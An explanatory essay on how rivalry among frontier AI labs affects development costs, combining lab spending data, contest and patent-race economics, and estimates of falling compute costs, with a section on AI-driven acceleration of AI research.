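# Whether competition raises the cost of AI development, and what a slower pace would involve

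## What AI development costs and what a race means

A frontier lab is a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These labs compete for customers, researchers, investors and chips, and together with the companies that build data centers they now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Critics say this competition wastes money and pushes labs to move faster than is safe. These two complaints need separate answers, because a race could easily make AI both cheaper and more dangerous. The complaint about money includes several different complaints, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a lab buys.

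### Where a frontier lab's money goes

The largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. Some compute goes to creating new models. The rest goes to inference, which means running models for customers, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question or has it work on a program. Development cost includes the compute, data and staff needed to create a model, but not the cost of serving customers.

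Creating a model is mostly trial and error. Researchers test changes to a model's design or training on small models, check whether the gains from the promising ones hold up on larger models, and discard most of the ideas. They also use compute to make synthetic data (training material written by other models) and to train models that are never released publicly. The final training run, which produces the named model, starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

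The final training run accounts for a small part of what a lab spends on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed what they paid for research computing. To estimate the cost of the Chinese labs' final runs, they divided the number of arithmetic operations in each run by the speed that chips achieve in practice, which gives chip-hours, and multiplied by an hourly rent of roughly $1.50 to $3. Final runs made up 12.3% of research computing spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though the MiniMax figure depends heavily on one family of video models and drops to about 12% without it. At OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion.

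A headline about what a model "cost to train" may therefore leave out most of what its maker spent on computing. This also suggests that followers might spend less to catch up, since a lab that knows which ideas worked can skip many of the failures. Denain and Wu looked for this in their numbers and found a sign of it at MiniMax but none at Z.ai. Their numbers cover only three companies, too few to settle the question.

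Epoch AI, the research group that published their study, has also broken down whole budgets where it could find the figures. As shares of total expenses, they look like this:

| Company and period | Compute for R&D | Compute for customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30%, staff and other combined | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
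| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The Anthropic row is the least reliable of the three because it is based on press reports of the company's own projections. Spending on data is hard to identify in any of the rows. The compute used to generate synthetic data counts as R&D compute, while fees for licensed text and pay for people who write or grade examples are presumably included in the other columns.

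OpenAI's audited accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, use different categories. According to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), OpenAI spent $34 billion that year: $19.2 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on the cost of revenue (which includes serving paying customers), $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.6 billion on administration. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, puts research and development at $7.8 billion for 2024. Denain and Wu's $5 billion for research computing would be about two thirds of that, with staff and everything else making up the rest.

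### Why data-center spending is a different number

The capital spending of big cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google is a poor measure of what AI development costs, though news coverage of the "cost of the AI race" often quotes it. Capital spending pays for long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and the chips inside them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that it had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

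Most of the world's AI compute is used for something other than developing frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of operating AI compute worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American labs together probably used less than half. The rest runs other systems, such as those that choose advertisements, or goes to other cloud customers. The labs also use some of their share to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and customers in 2025. If the other labs were roughly similar, at most about a quarter of the world's AI compute was used to develop frontier models. Final training runs would have taken a few percent.

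OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A cloud company buys the chips, records the purchase as capital spending, and earns the money back over several years in rent, which the lab records as an operating expense. Anyone who adds the cloud company's capital spending to the lab's rent counts the same chips twice. Future commitments can also distort cost estimates. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), but much of that money falls due in the 2030s and 2040s.

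### Three meanings of "competition raises costs"

In the plainest sense, competition raises the cost of AI development when labs together spend more than they would without trying to beat each other.

Rivalry can also raise the price of inputs, because labs bid against one another for the same chips and the same few hundred researchers. Anthropic's accounts probably show this effect. In the third quarter of 2026 it used $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which, according to its filing, "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Rivalry need not be the reason, since a surge in customer demand would also make chips scarce. A higher price is also partly a transfer to the seller, which may itself be a competitor. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which runs a frontier lab of its own,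 has agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

The third meaning is the cost of a given capability, or what a lab must spend to build a model that reaches a fixed score on a fixed set of tests. Competition could raise this cost if secretive labs repeat each other's failed experiments, or lower it if labs search harder for cheaper methods and copy what works.

Competition can raise both total spending on AI and the price of compute while lowering the cost of reaching a given level of capability. Suppose a country's only lab spends $4 billion in a year and builds a model that scores 50 on some test. If there were two labs instead, each might spend $6 billion for fear of the other, and their bidding might raise the price of compute by a quarter. But they would also search much harder for efficient methods. By the end of the year, either lab might be able to build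 a model that scores 50 for $1 billion, and their best models might score well above that.

Total spending has tripled, from $4 billion to $12 billion, and input prices have risen by 25%. The cost of the original capability has fallen by three quarters, so even if both labs build it separately, together they pay $2 billion for what used to cost $4 billion. It is therefore true of this country both that competition made AI development more expensive and that it made AI cheaper. Neither claim shows whether the country is safer, because more people, including careless ones, can afford to build a model that costs a quarter as much.

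Lower prices for customers reduce a lab's profit, as higher costs do, but they don't add to the cost of developing a model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. She suggests that pressure from cheaper rivals may be the cause.

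### What makes a race

A race requires a prize for reaching a goal first, rivals close enough behind to take it, and uncertainty about how far along those rivals are. Two supermarkets on the same street can compete for decades without racing, because there is no goal for either to reach first. When AI developers are in a race, each one's choices on speed, spending and safety come to depend on what the others do or may do. Writers on AI call this race dynamics.

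AI companies compete for a small advantage with each release, and possibly for one very large one. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor research profile, many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has the better model for a task, then shift it back after the next release. If this were the only competition, coming second would do little harm. The large advantage would be a lead that helps the leader get further ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

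Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A lab with a four-month lead cannot expect to keep it if it spends a year on extra testing.

As for uncertainty, the labs estimate one another's strength much as outsiders do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) had to base its figure for Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025 largely on a memo in which OpenAI gave its investors its own estimate of its competitor. That memo put Anthropic at about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Reported cloud bills put it at 42% of OpenAI's spending, and Epoch AI can suggest several reasons for the gap without being able to choose among them. What goes on in the research itself is harder still to see. A lab that knew it was a year ahead could afford to spend some of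 that year on caution, and one that knew it was hopelessly behind might give up. Not knowing, both have a reason to hurry. (Certainty would not always help. Two labs that knew they were neck and neck might hurry more.)

### The competitors, and the two races

As of December 2026 the main American competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, the lab inside Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each one used at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, give a rough idea of scale:

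| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The order may well have changed since. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute budget in 2026, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. These companies do more business with one another than the word "race" implies. Google, for instance, invests in Anthropic, supplies it with chips, buys its models and sells a competing product.

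The best-known Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, and larger technology companies such as Alibaba also build models. Several of these companies release open-weight models, so they compete on price as well as capability. Over roughly comparable twelve-month periods, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million, while OpenAI spent $5 billion.

There are two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. Companies compete for customers and investors, while governments care about military and intelligence advantage. In 2026 the American government began to treat models as a source of that advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations described reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, and an order from the Commerce Department that Anthropic cut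 off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The race between countries is also harder to regulate, because a government can set rules for every company on its territory but no one has that authority over both governments.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. In practice, a model would produce a better one by writing code, proposing and running experiments, and reading the results. The better model would do the same work faster or with better judgment, so the next one would arrive sooner.

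On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a report called "When AI Builds Itself". According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its systems, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. It also said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, and that the world should have the option to slow down. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had just filed to sell shares. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought the figures showed a helpful tool rather than a great leap.

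Measuring by code certainly overstates how much AI speeds up research. In a 100-day research project that is half programming, AI that makes the programming eight times faster would cut those 50 days to about 6. The whole project would still take about 56 days, so it would be only 1.8 times faster. Experiments also limit the speed-up because they need chips. Epoch AI notes that testing whether a new method works at scale often takes a great deal of compute, and a lab with AI researchers that could work around the clock would still have to wait for it. How much this would slow research is one of the main disagreements about how fast AI could accelerate its own development.

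By November the evidence had become stronger, though outsiders could see little of it. Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Three days later METR, an outside evaluator with unusually deep access, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too.

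Interest in the pace of AI development grew so quickly because models can help to build their successors. If each model shortens the wait for the next, a small lead may become a large one, which raises the reward for being first. People also have less time to examine each model before it helps to build the next, and much of the acceleration happens inside companies before they release a product. Anthropic has since begun to publish measurements of its internal pace of development: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its compute goes. On December 4, Kaplan replied to a proposal for common limits from Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI. Kaplan wrote that, while researchers remain unsure how to make models reliably do what people intend, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

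## The case that rivalry raises costs

Economists studied races for patents and monopolies before language models existed, and their work gives several reasons to expect rivals to spend more than a lone developer would. Rivals spend money to take the prize from each other, repeat each other's work, pay extra to finish early, and bid up the price of whatever they all need.

### Spending to take the prize

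A contest is a competition in which spending more raises one's chance of winning a prize at rivals' expense. Lawsuits, elections and patent races are all contests. The theory grew out of an argument about monopoly. According to the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests*, Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that economists underestimated the harm monopolies do because they ignored what companies spend to obtain them. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, faced 600 lawsuits over the telephone patent. If companies spend most of a monopoly's future profits on lawyers and lobbyists, those profits are a loss to society as well as to the monopoly's customers.

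In 1980 Tullock proposed a simple formula that much of the later work uses: each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A lab that spends $2 billion while its rivals together spend $6 billion has a 25% chance. Call the prize V, the lab's own spending x, and its rivals' combined spending Y. The lab's expected profit is then

V · x/(x + Y) − x

An extra dollar raises the lab's chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The lab should keep spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

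V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1

If there are n identical labs, they all spend the same amount, so Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the equation gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each lab therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. Corchón derives the same result in a more general form in *The theory of contests*.

For a prize of $900 billion (an invented figure), the formula gives:

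| Labs | Each spends | All spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $225 billion | $450 billion | $225 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | $600 billion | $100 billion |
| 5 | $144 billion | $720 billion | $36 billion |

As more labs join, each one spends less, but the total rises towards the full value of the prize. The labs would be better off if they all spent less. If two labs each cut their spending in half, each would still have an even chance of winning and would save $112.5 billion. But then an extra dollar of spending would add two dollars to a lab's expected winnings, so each would be tempted to spend more.

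These totals depend on how strongly spending affects the outcome. Corchón's version includes a number for this strength, which Tullock's formula sets to 1. If it is one half, three labs spend $300 billion instead of $600 billion, and if winning is pure luck, they spend nothing. Nobody has measured this number for AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs whose odds depend on who arrives first. Gan had to choose the strength of that effect so that the labs would race at an assumed speed.

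Unequal rivals also spend less. Suppose two equal labs face a third that must pay twice as much for the same progress. By Corchón's formulas, the third lab does best to spend nothing, and total spending falls back from $600 billion to $450 billion. Competitors can also hold back in a contest with many rounds, which is closer to how labs compete from one model release to the next. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total effort in such contests stays below the value of the prize, partly because competitors become discouraged.

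Other changes to the model push spending up. When three rivals move in turn and each sees what the earlier ones have spent, they use up 79% of the prize, compared with 67% when they all choose at once. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that revealing rivals' efforts always raises the total in contests like Tullock's. Announcing a giant data center may therefore provoke rivals more than it deters them. In contests with many entrants where cost rises with the square of effort, *Success functions in large contests* (2024) finds that competitors spend a larger fraction of a bigger prize, and more than the prize is worth if it is big enough. In the laboratory experiments that *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reviews, people also tend to overspend.

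None of this shows that the money AI labs spend is wasted. In Tullock's model, a single lab would spend nothing because it would already have the prize, but a real lab with no rivals would still have to pay for chips, staff and experiments. The model includes only what labs spend to win a share from each other, and in it that spending produces nothing. Corchón separates such contests, which include fights for monopoly rights, from those that produce something useful, such as research. A government that cared only about the public good would stop many of the first kind and might subsidize many of the second.

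Corchón's equations also cover a prize that grows with spending. Suppose every dollar the labs spend adds 50 cents to the $900 billion prize, perhaps because better models attract more customers. Two labs would then spend $450 billion each, twice as much as before. But the prize would grow to $1,350 billion, and each lab's expected profit would still be $225 billion. The race would be no more wasteful than before, because the prize would grow by as much as the labs' combined spending, $450 billion.

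### Racing for a patent

Tullock's formula does not include time. Labs in a race care about when they succeed as well as whether they do. Around 1980, economists built models that account for both in order to study patents.

*Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm pays for its research program once, at the start. A bigger program is likely to succeed sooner, but the exact date depends on luck. Loury found that each firm spends less as rivals are added, but the first success still comes sooner because more firms are trying.

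Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one of Loury's assumptions by having firms pay running costs until one of them wins. Each firm then spends more per year as rivals are added, the opposite of Loury's result.

The difference comes from whether a firm's spending stops when a rival wins. In Loury's model, the firm has already paid, so another rival makes each dollar less likely to earn anything without reducing the bill. In Lee and Wilde's model, the firm stops paying when a rival wins. A firm deciding whether to speed up also compares winning now with staying in a race it might win later. More rivals make staying in less valuable, so the firm has more reason to hurry.

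To show the size of these effects, a numerical example assumes a prize of $900 billion, a discount rate of 10% a year, and research in which quadrupling spending doubles the rate of success. In each model, research is assumed to be productive enough that in a two-lab race, either lab's work alone would take five years on average to succeed.

| Costs and number of labs | Each lab pays | All labs pay on average | Average wait for the first success |
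|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front, 2 labs | $108 billion at the start | $216 billion | 2.5 years |
| Up-front, 3 labs | $91 billion at the start | $273 billion | 1.8 years |
| Running, 2 labs | $68 billion a year | $338 billion | 2.5 years |
| Running, 3 labs | $83 billion a year | $374 billion | 1.5 years |

Total spending rises in both cases when a third lab joins. With running costs, each lab spends more per year, but the race ends a year sooner, so the average lab's spending over the whole race falls from $169 billion to $125 billion.

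Frontier labs have both up-front and running costs. A long data center lease resembles the up-front payment in Loury's model, at least if the lab can't use the building for anything else. Salaries and short-term compute contracts are more like the running costs in Lee and Wilde's model. A lab could therefore respond to a new rival by signing fewer long leases while hiring faster.

In both models, each firm spends more than would be best for the group because it ignores how its own effort lowers the others' chances. Loury also found that too many firms may enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society, and that firms may do research too fast while taking too few risks.

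Loury's comparison leaves out any benefit to society beyond what the winner collects. This is a large omission, because most studies find that research is worth more to society than to the company that pays for it (Gilbert 2006, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*). Racing firms could duplicate a great deal of work and still do too little research overall. In Sah and Stiglitz's model (*The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*), the total amount of research is lower than society would want and doesn't depend on the number of firms.

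A better argument for expecting a lone lab to spend less is that its new model would replace revenue it already earns. Suppose a monopolist earns $30 billion a year from its current model and could earn $40 billion from a new one that makes the old one obsolete. The new model would add only $10 billion a year to the monopolist's revenue, but it would bring in $40 billion for a newcomer who took over the market. Gilbert traces this argument to Kenneth Arrow, who made it in 1962. It assumes that the winner can keep others from copying the invention. When they can copy it, theory generally predicts the opposite, because more rivals leave each inventor with a smaller share and less reason to invest. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so frontier labs have much weaker protection than Arrow assumed. A lab might still spend as if the winner would keep the whole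 market if it believed that a short lead would let its models build better models and pull further ahead.

Another weakness of the early patent models is that each firm picks one level of spending and never changes it. Reinganum objected that a reasonable model must let firms adjust as the race unfolds. Once economists allowed this, the results became much less consistent. Gilbert describes models in which close rivals compete hard and a firm that falls far behind gives up, and others in which the laggard spends more than the leader to catch up. The patent-race literature supports the claim that rivalry *can* raise total research spending, but it can't show how much of today's spending would disappear if there were fewer labs.

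### Doing the same work twice

Labs keep most of their research secret, including the failures. A lab that discovers that a promising change to a model's design doesn't work at scale has good reason not to tell its competitors, who may then spend money testing the same idea. The duplicated spending could be large. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about $4.5 billion, excluding final training runs. Some of that must have gone to questions that Google or Anthropic had already answered, but outsiders can't tell how much.

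Repeated work can still be useful. Suppose an experiment costs $100 million and has a 30% chance of producing a useful method. If two labs try different versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%, so the second lab's $100 million adds 21 percentage points. If both labs run the same experiment and would get the same result, the chance stays at 30%, and the second $100 million only duplicates the answer. Real cases fall somewhere in between. If firms in a race take too few risks, as some fear, labs may all choose the safest-looking approach, and they will then learn less from each other's attempts than if they had tried different ones.

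Even useful repetition costs more without coordination. A single lab planning both experiments could run the second only if the first failed. It would have the same 51% chance of success but spend $170 million on average instead of $200 million. It could also use what went wrong the first time to improve the second attempt.

Running the experiments one at a time saves money but causes delay, because 70% of the time the lab has to wait for a second experiment. A company with no competitors might still run both at once if it wanted the result quickly. Some of the apparent duplication between rivals is therefore work that a single organization in a hurry would also have paid for.

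### Paying for haste

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered a project with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of working. Under a variety of assumptions, a team can reduce the expected time to finish, but each further cut of the same size raises the expected cost by more than the last.

Suppose each approach costs $100 million, takes three months and has a 20% chance of success. A lab can try them one at a time or several at once until one works.

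| Approaches tried at once | Average time | Average cost | Cost of each month saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 months | $500 million | – |
| 2 | 8.3 months | $556 million | $8 million |
| 4 | 5.1 months | $678 million | $37.5 million |
| 8 | 3.6 months | $961 million | $192 million |

Trying two approaches at once is good value because it saves more than six months for $56 million. Going from four to eight saves only about six weeks and costs $284 million, because at least one of the first four would usually have worked, making the additional four unnecessary. A lab with no close rival would probably stop at two or four, but one that expected to lose the market if it came second might pay for all eight.

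Other ways to finish sooner get more expensive in the same way. A lab can add people to a project, though each new person helps less than the last. It can also start the next step before the results of the previous one are in, and throw the work away if those results are bad. For a frontier lab, this might mean starting a large training run before the small tests are finished.

The evidence from real projects is old and comes from other industries. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) examined the trade-off between time and cost for 29 product innovations and what made it steeper for some than for others. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of 20 projects to build factories abroad with American technology, found that saving time cost proportionally more when the project was large or when nobody had yet used the technology commercially. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, but numbers from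 factories built half a century ago should not be applied to training runs.

The cost of reaching a given AI capability keeps falling, so a lab that waits can often get the same result for less. This is an added reason to think that haste is expensive in AI. Haste doesn't always raise costs, however. A shorter project requires fewer months of rent and salaries, and Scherer identified some cases in which the usual relationship between speed and cost might not hold.

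### Bidding for chips, power and people

Labs in a hurry also need chips, power and researchers at the same time. It takes years to build a chip factory or a power plant, and about as long to train a good researcher, so in the short run extra demand mostly raises prices. Anthropic's expensive short-term compute is one likely example. Data centers' demand for electricity can also raise bills for people unconnected to AI.

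Bidding between labs is easiest to see in researchers' pay. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a competitor look desperate, and Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people could get offers of that size and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. But the New York Times reported that summer that Meta had hired one 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years, roughly half of what OpenAI is thought to have spent on final training runs in 2024. Pay this high is hard to explain without rivalry. A lab with no competitors would only have to pay researchers enough to keep them from leaving for universities or finance, which would cost far less.

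A few famous pay packages are weak evidence of what most researchers earn, and high pay is a different kind of cost from duplicated experiments. If two labs competing for 500 researchers raise their pay from $1 million to $5 million a year, the labs' costs rise by $2 billion a year. But if the same people do the same work as before, that money has only moved from the labs to the researchers, and society has used up no extra resources. Running an identical experiment twice, by contrast, uses electricity and chip time that could have been used for something else.

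Some of the bidding does use up resources. High pay draws people out of universities and other industries, which lose the work those people would have done. Researchers who change labs every year leave projects half finished. High chip prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which are useful if demand lasts but otherwise wasteful. High pay and high prices also attract students into the field and suppliers into the market, which eventually eases the shortage.

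A dollar of extra salary raises a lab's development cost as much as a dollar of wasted electricity, but the distinction matters to anyone who hopes to save money by slowing the race. If labs stopped bidding against each other for staff, much of what they saved would be pay their researchers lost, whereas ending the repetition of each other's failed experiments would free chips and electricity for other uses.

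## The case that scale and demand set costs

The high cost of AI may come more from the computing needed to create better models and the heavy demand for their output than from competition. Competition might even lower the cost, since rivals cut prices and look for methods that need less compute.

### Bigger runs buy better models

A given increase in compute improves a monopolist's models as much as it improves those of a lab in a race. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points on average. At that rate, a developer still using GPT-4's methods would have needed about 500 times GPT-4's compute to match GPT-5.

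*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT was released. That growth would account for about 0.25 of the 0.55 points by which the best models have been improving each year, and better methods would account for the rest.

The balance between compute and better methods may have shifted since then. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A lab with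 no competitors would still want very large data centers to look for the next such advance.

### Customers need chips too

Labs' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Suppose a lab expects its customers to need three times as much computing every year, and a data center takes two years to build. Whether or not it has a rival, the lab must start building today to have nine times its present capacity in two years. If demand only doubles each year, even a monopolist that built for tripling will need only four times its present capacity, and more than half of what it has will stand idle.

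Labs are also large users of their own models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, still finance most of what labs spend. This is the weak point in the argument that scale and demand set costs. Future demand may justify the investment, but some investors may instead be betting on which lab will win.

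Demand can also cause shortages without a race. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. If demand grows threefold a year, chips will become scarce and expensive even with one frontier lab. That lab would still have to bid against companies that use AI chips for other purposes, such as advertising. But it would have more bargaining power than five competing labs and could hold back orders to keep prices down.

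### How competition lowers prices

The price of a fixed quality of AI output has fallen very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year over five years. A $50,000 car whose price fell that fast would cost $296 two years later.

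Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. To estimate the effect of competition, they used open-weight models as a comparison. Any hosting company can run these, so their prices should stay close to cost. If prices in the whole market fall faster, shrinking profit margins may explain the difference. Their figures imply this breakdown, in which the three causes multiply to give the total:

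| Benchmark | Better methods | Cheaper chips | Shrinking margins | Total yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.2× | 1.4× | 1.2× | 5.3× |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.3× | 1.4× | 2.5× | 11.7× |

The margins column is the least certain. On the mathematics benchmark, the 90% range for the yearly fall is 1.9× to 11.3× for open-weight models and 5.3× to 25.9× for all models. These ranges overlap, so the true difference could be zero. The column also omits any effect rivalry had on the search for better methods, which could be larger than its effect on margins.

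These prices are for running a finished model, but they also affect development costs because labs run models to produce training data and carry out reinforcement learning. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and did more reasoning before answering.

Chinese open-weight models have pushed prices down furthest at the cheaper end. In April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the best score on a test of teaching knowledge, and it cost $15 to have it read a million tokens (words or pieces of words). By mid-2025, according to *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), Alibaba's small open-weight model Qwen 3 8B almost matched that score for 3.5 cents.

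*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that AI will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several suppliers selling almost the same thing at close to cost. But many buyers still pay extra for the best AI. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026).

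Competition between chip designs may also lower the cost of computing. Google's TPU chips are an alternative to Nvidia's, and Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in one quarter. A lab that can use either chip can bargain with both suppliers. The cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year, but it is hard to say how much of that decline comes from competition among chip makers.

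### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

According to Ho and colleagues, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Measuring this is difficult because benchmarks go out of date. An old model gets almost nothing right on a hard new test, and a new model gets almost everything right on an easy old one. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, using models that had taken at least four of the tests. Their formula is

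score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once.

The next step separates better methods from more compute:

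C = k · ln(F) + b

F is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

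The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Llama family | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

If extra compute helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their size, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold. They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on small and large runs, which may be wrong.

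Other estimates differ widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed for image recognition fell 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The studies of language models that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed mostly range from threefold to tenfold a year. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. That shows how little compute a follower needs to catch up, but the figure of 60 depends on the weight the author chose for each level.

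The sixfold estimate may also be out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains have sped up by the same amount, a sixfold fall now takes about six months.

### What a year's wait would save

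At the sixfold rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop now would cost about $167 million a year later. It would still cost $1 billion at the lowest estimate in the Llama table, and $20 million at the highest.

The $167 million figure assumes that the whole project gets cheaper at the same rate, but Ho and colleagues measured only final training runs, which make up roughly a tenth of research computing. If the final run accounts for $100 million of the $1 billion, it would cost $17 million a year later. A lab that repeated every experiment at the old price would still spend $917 million, whereas one that already knew which ideas had worked could spend far less than $167 million.

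On one reading of the example, a lab pays a large premium to be first. The leader pays an extra $833 million to have the capability a year early. A lab that stays four months behind, as the best open-weight models do, would pay only $550 million. The premium is a cost of rivalry if labs pay it mainly because they fear one another.

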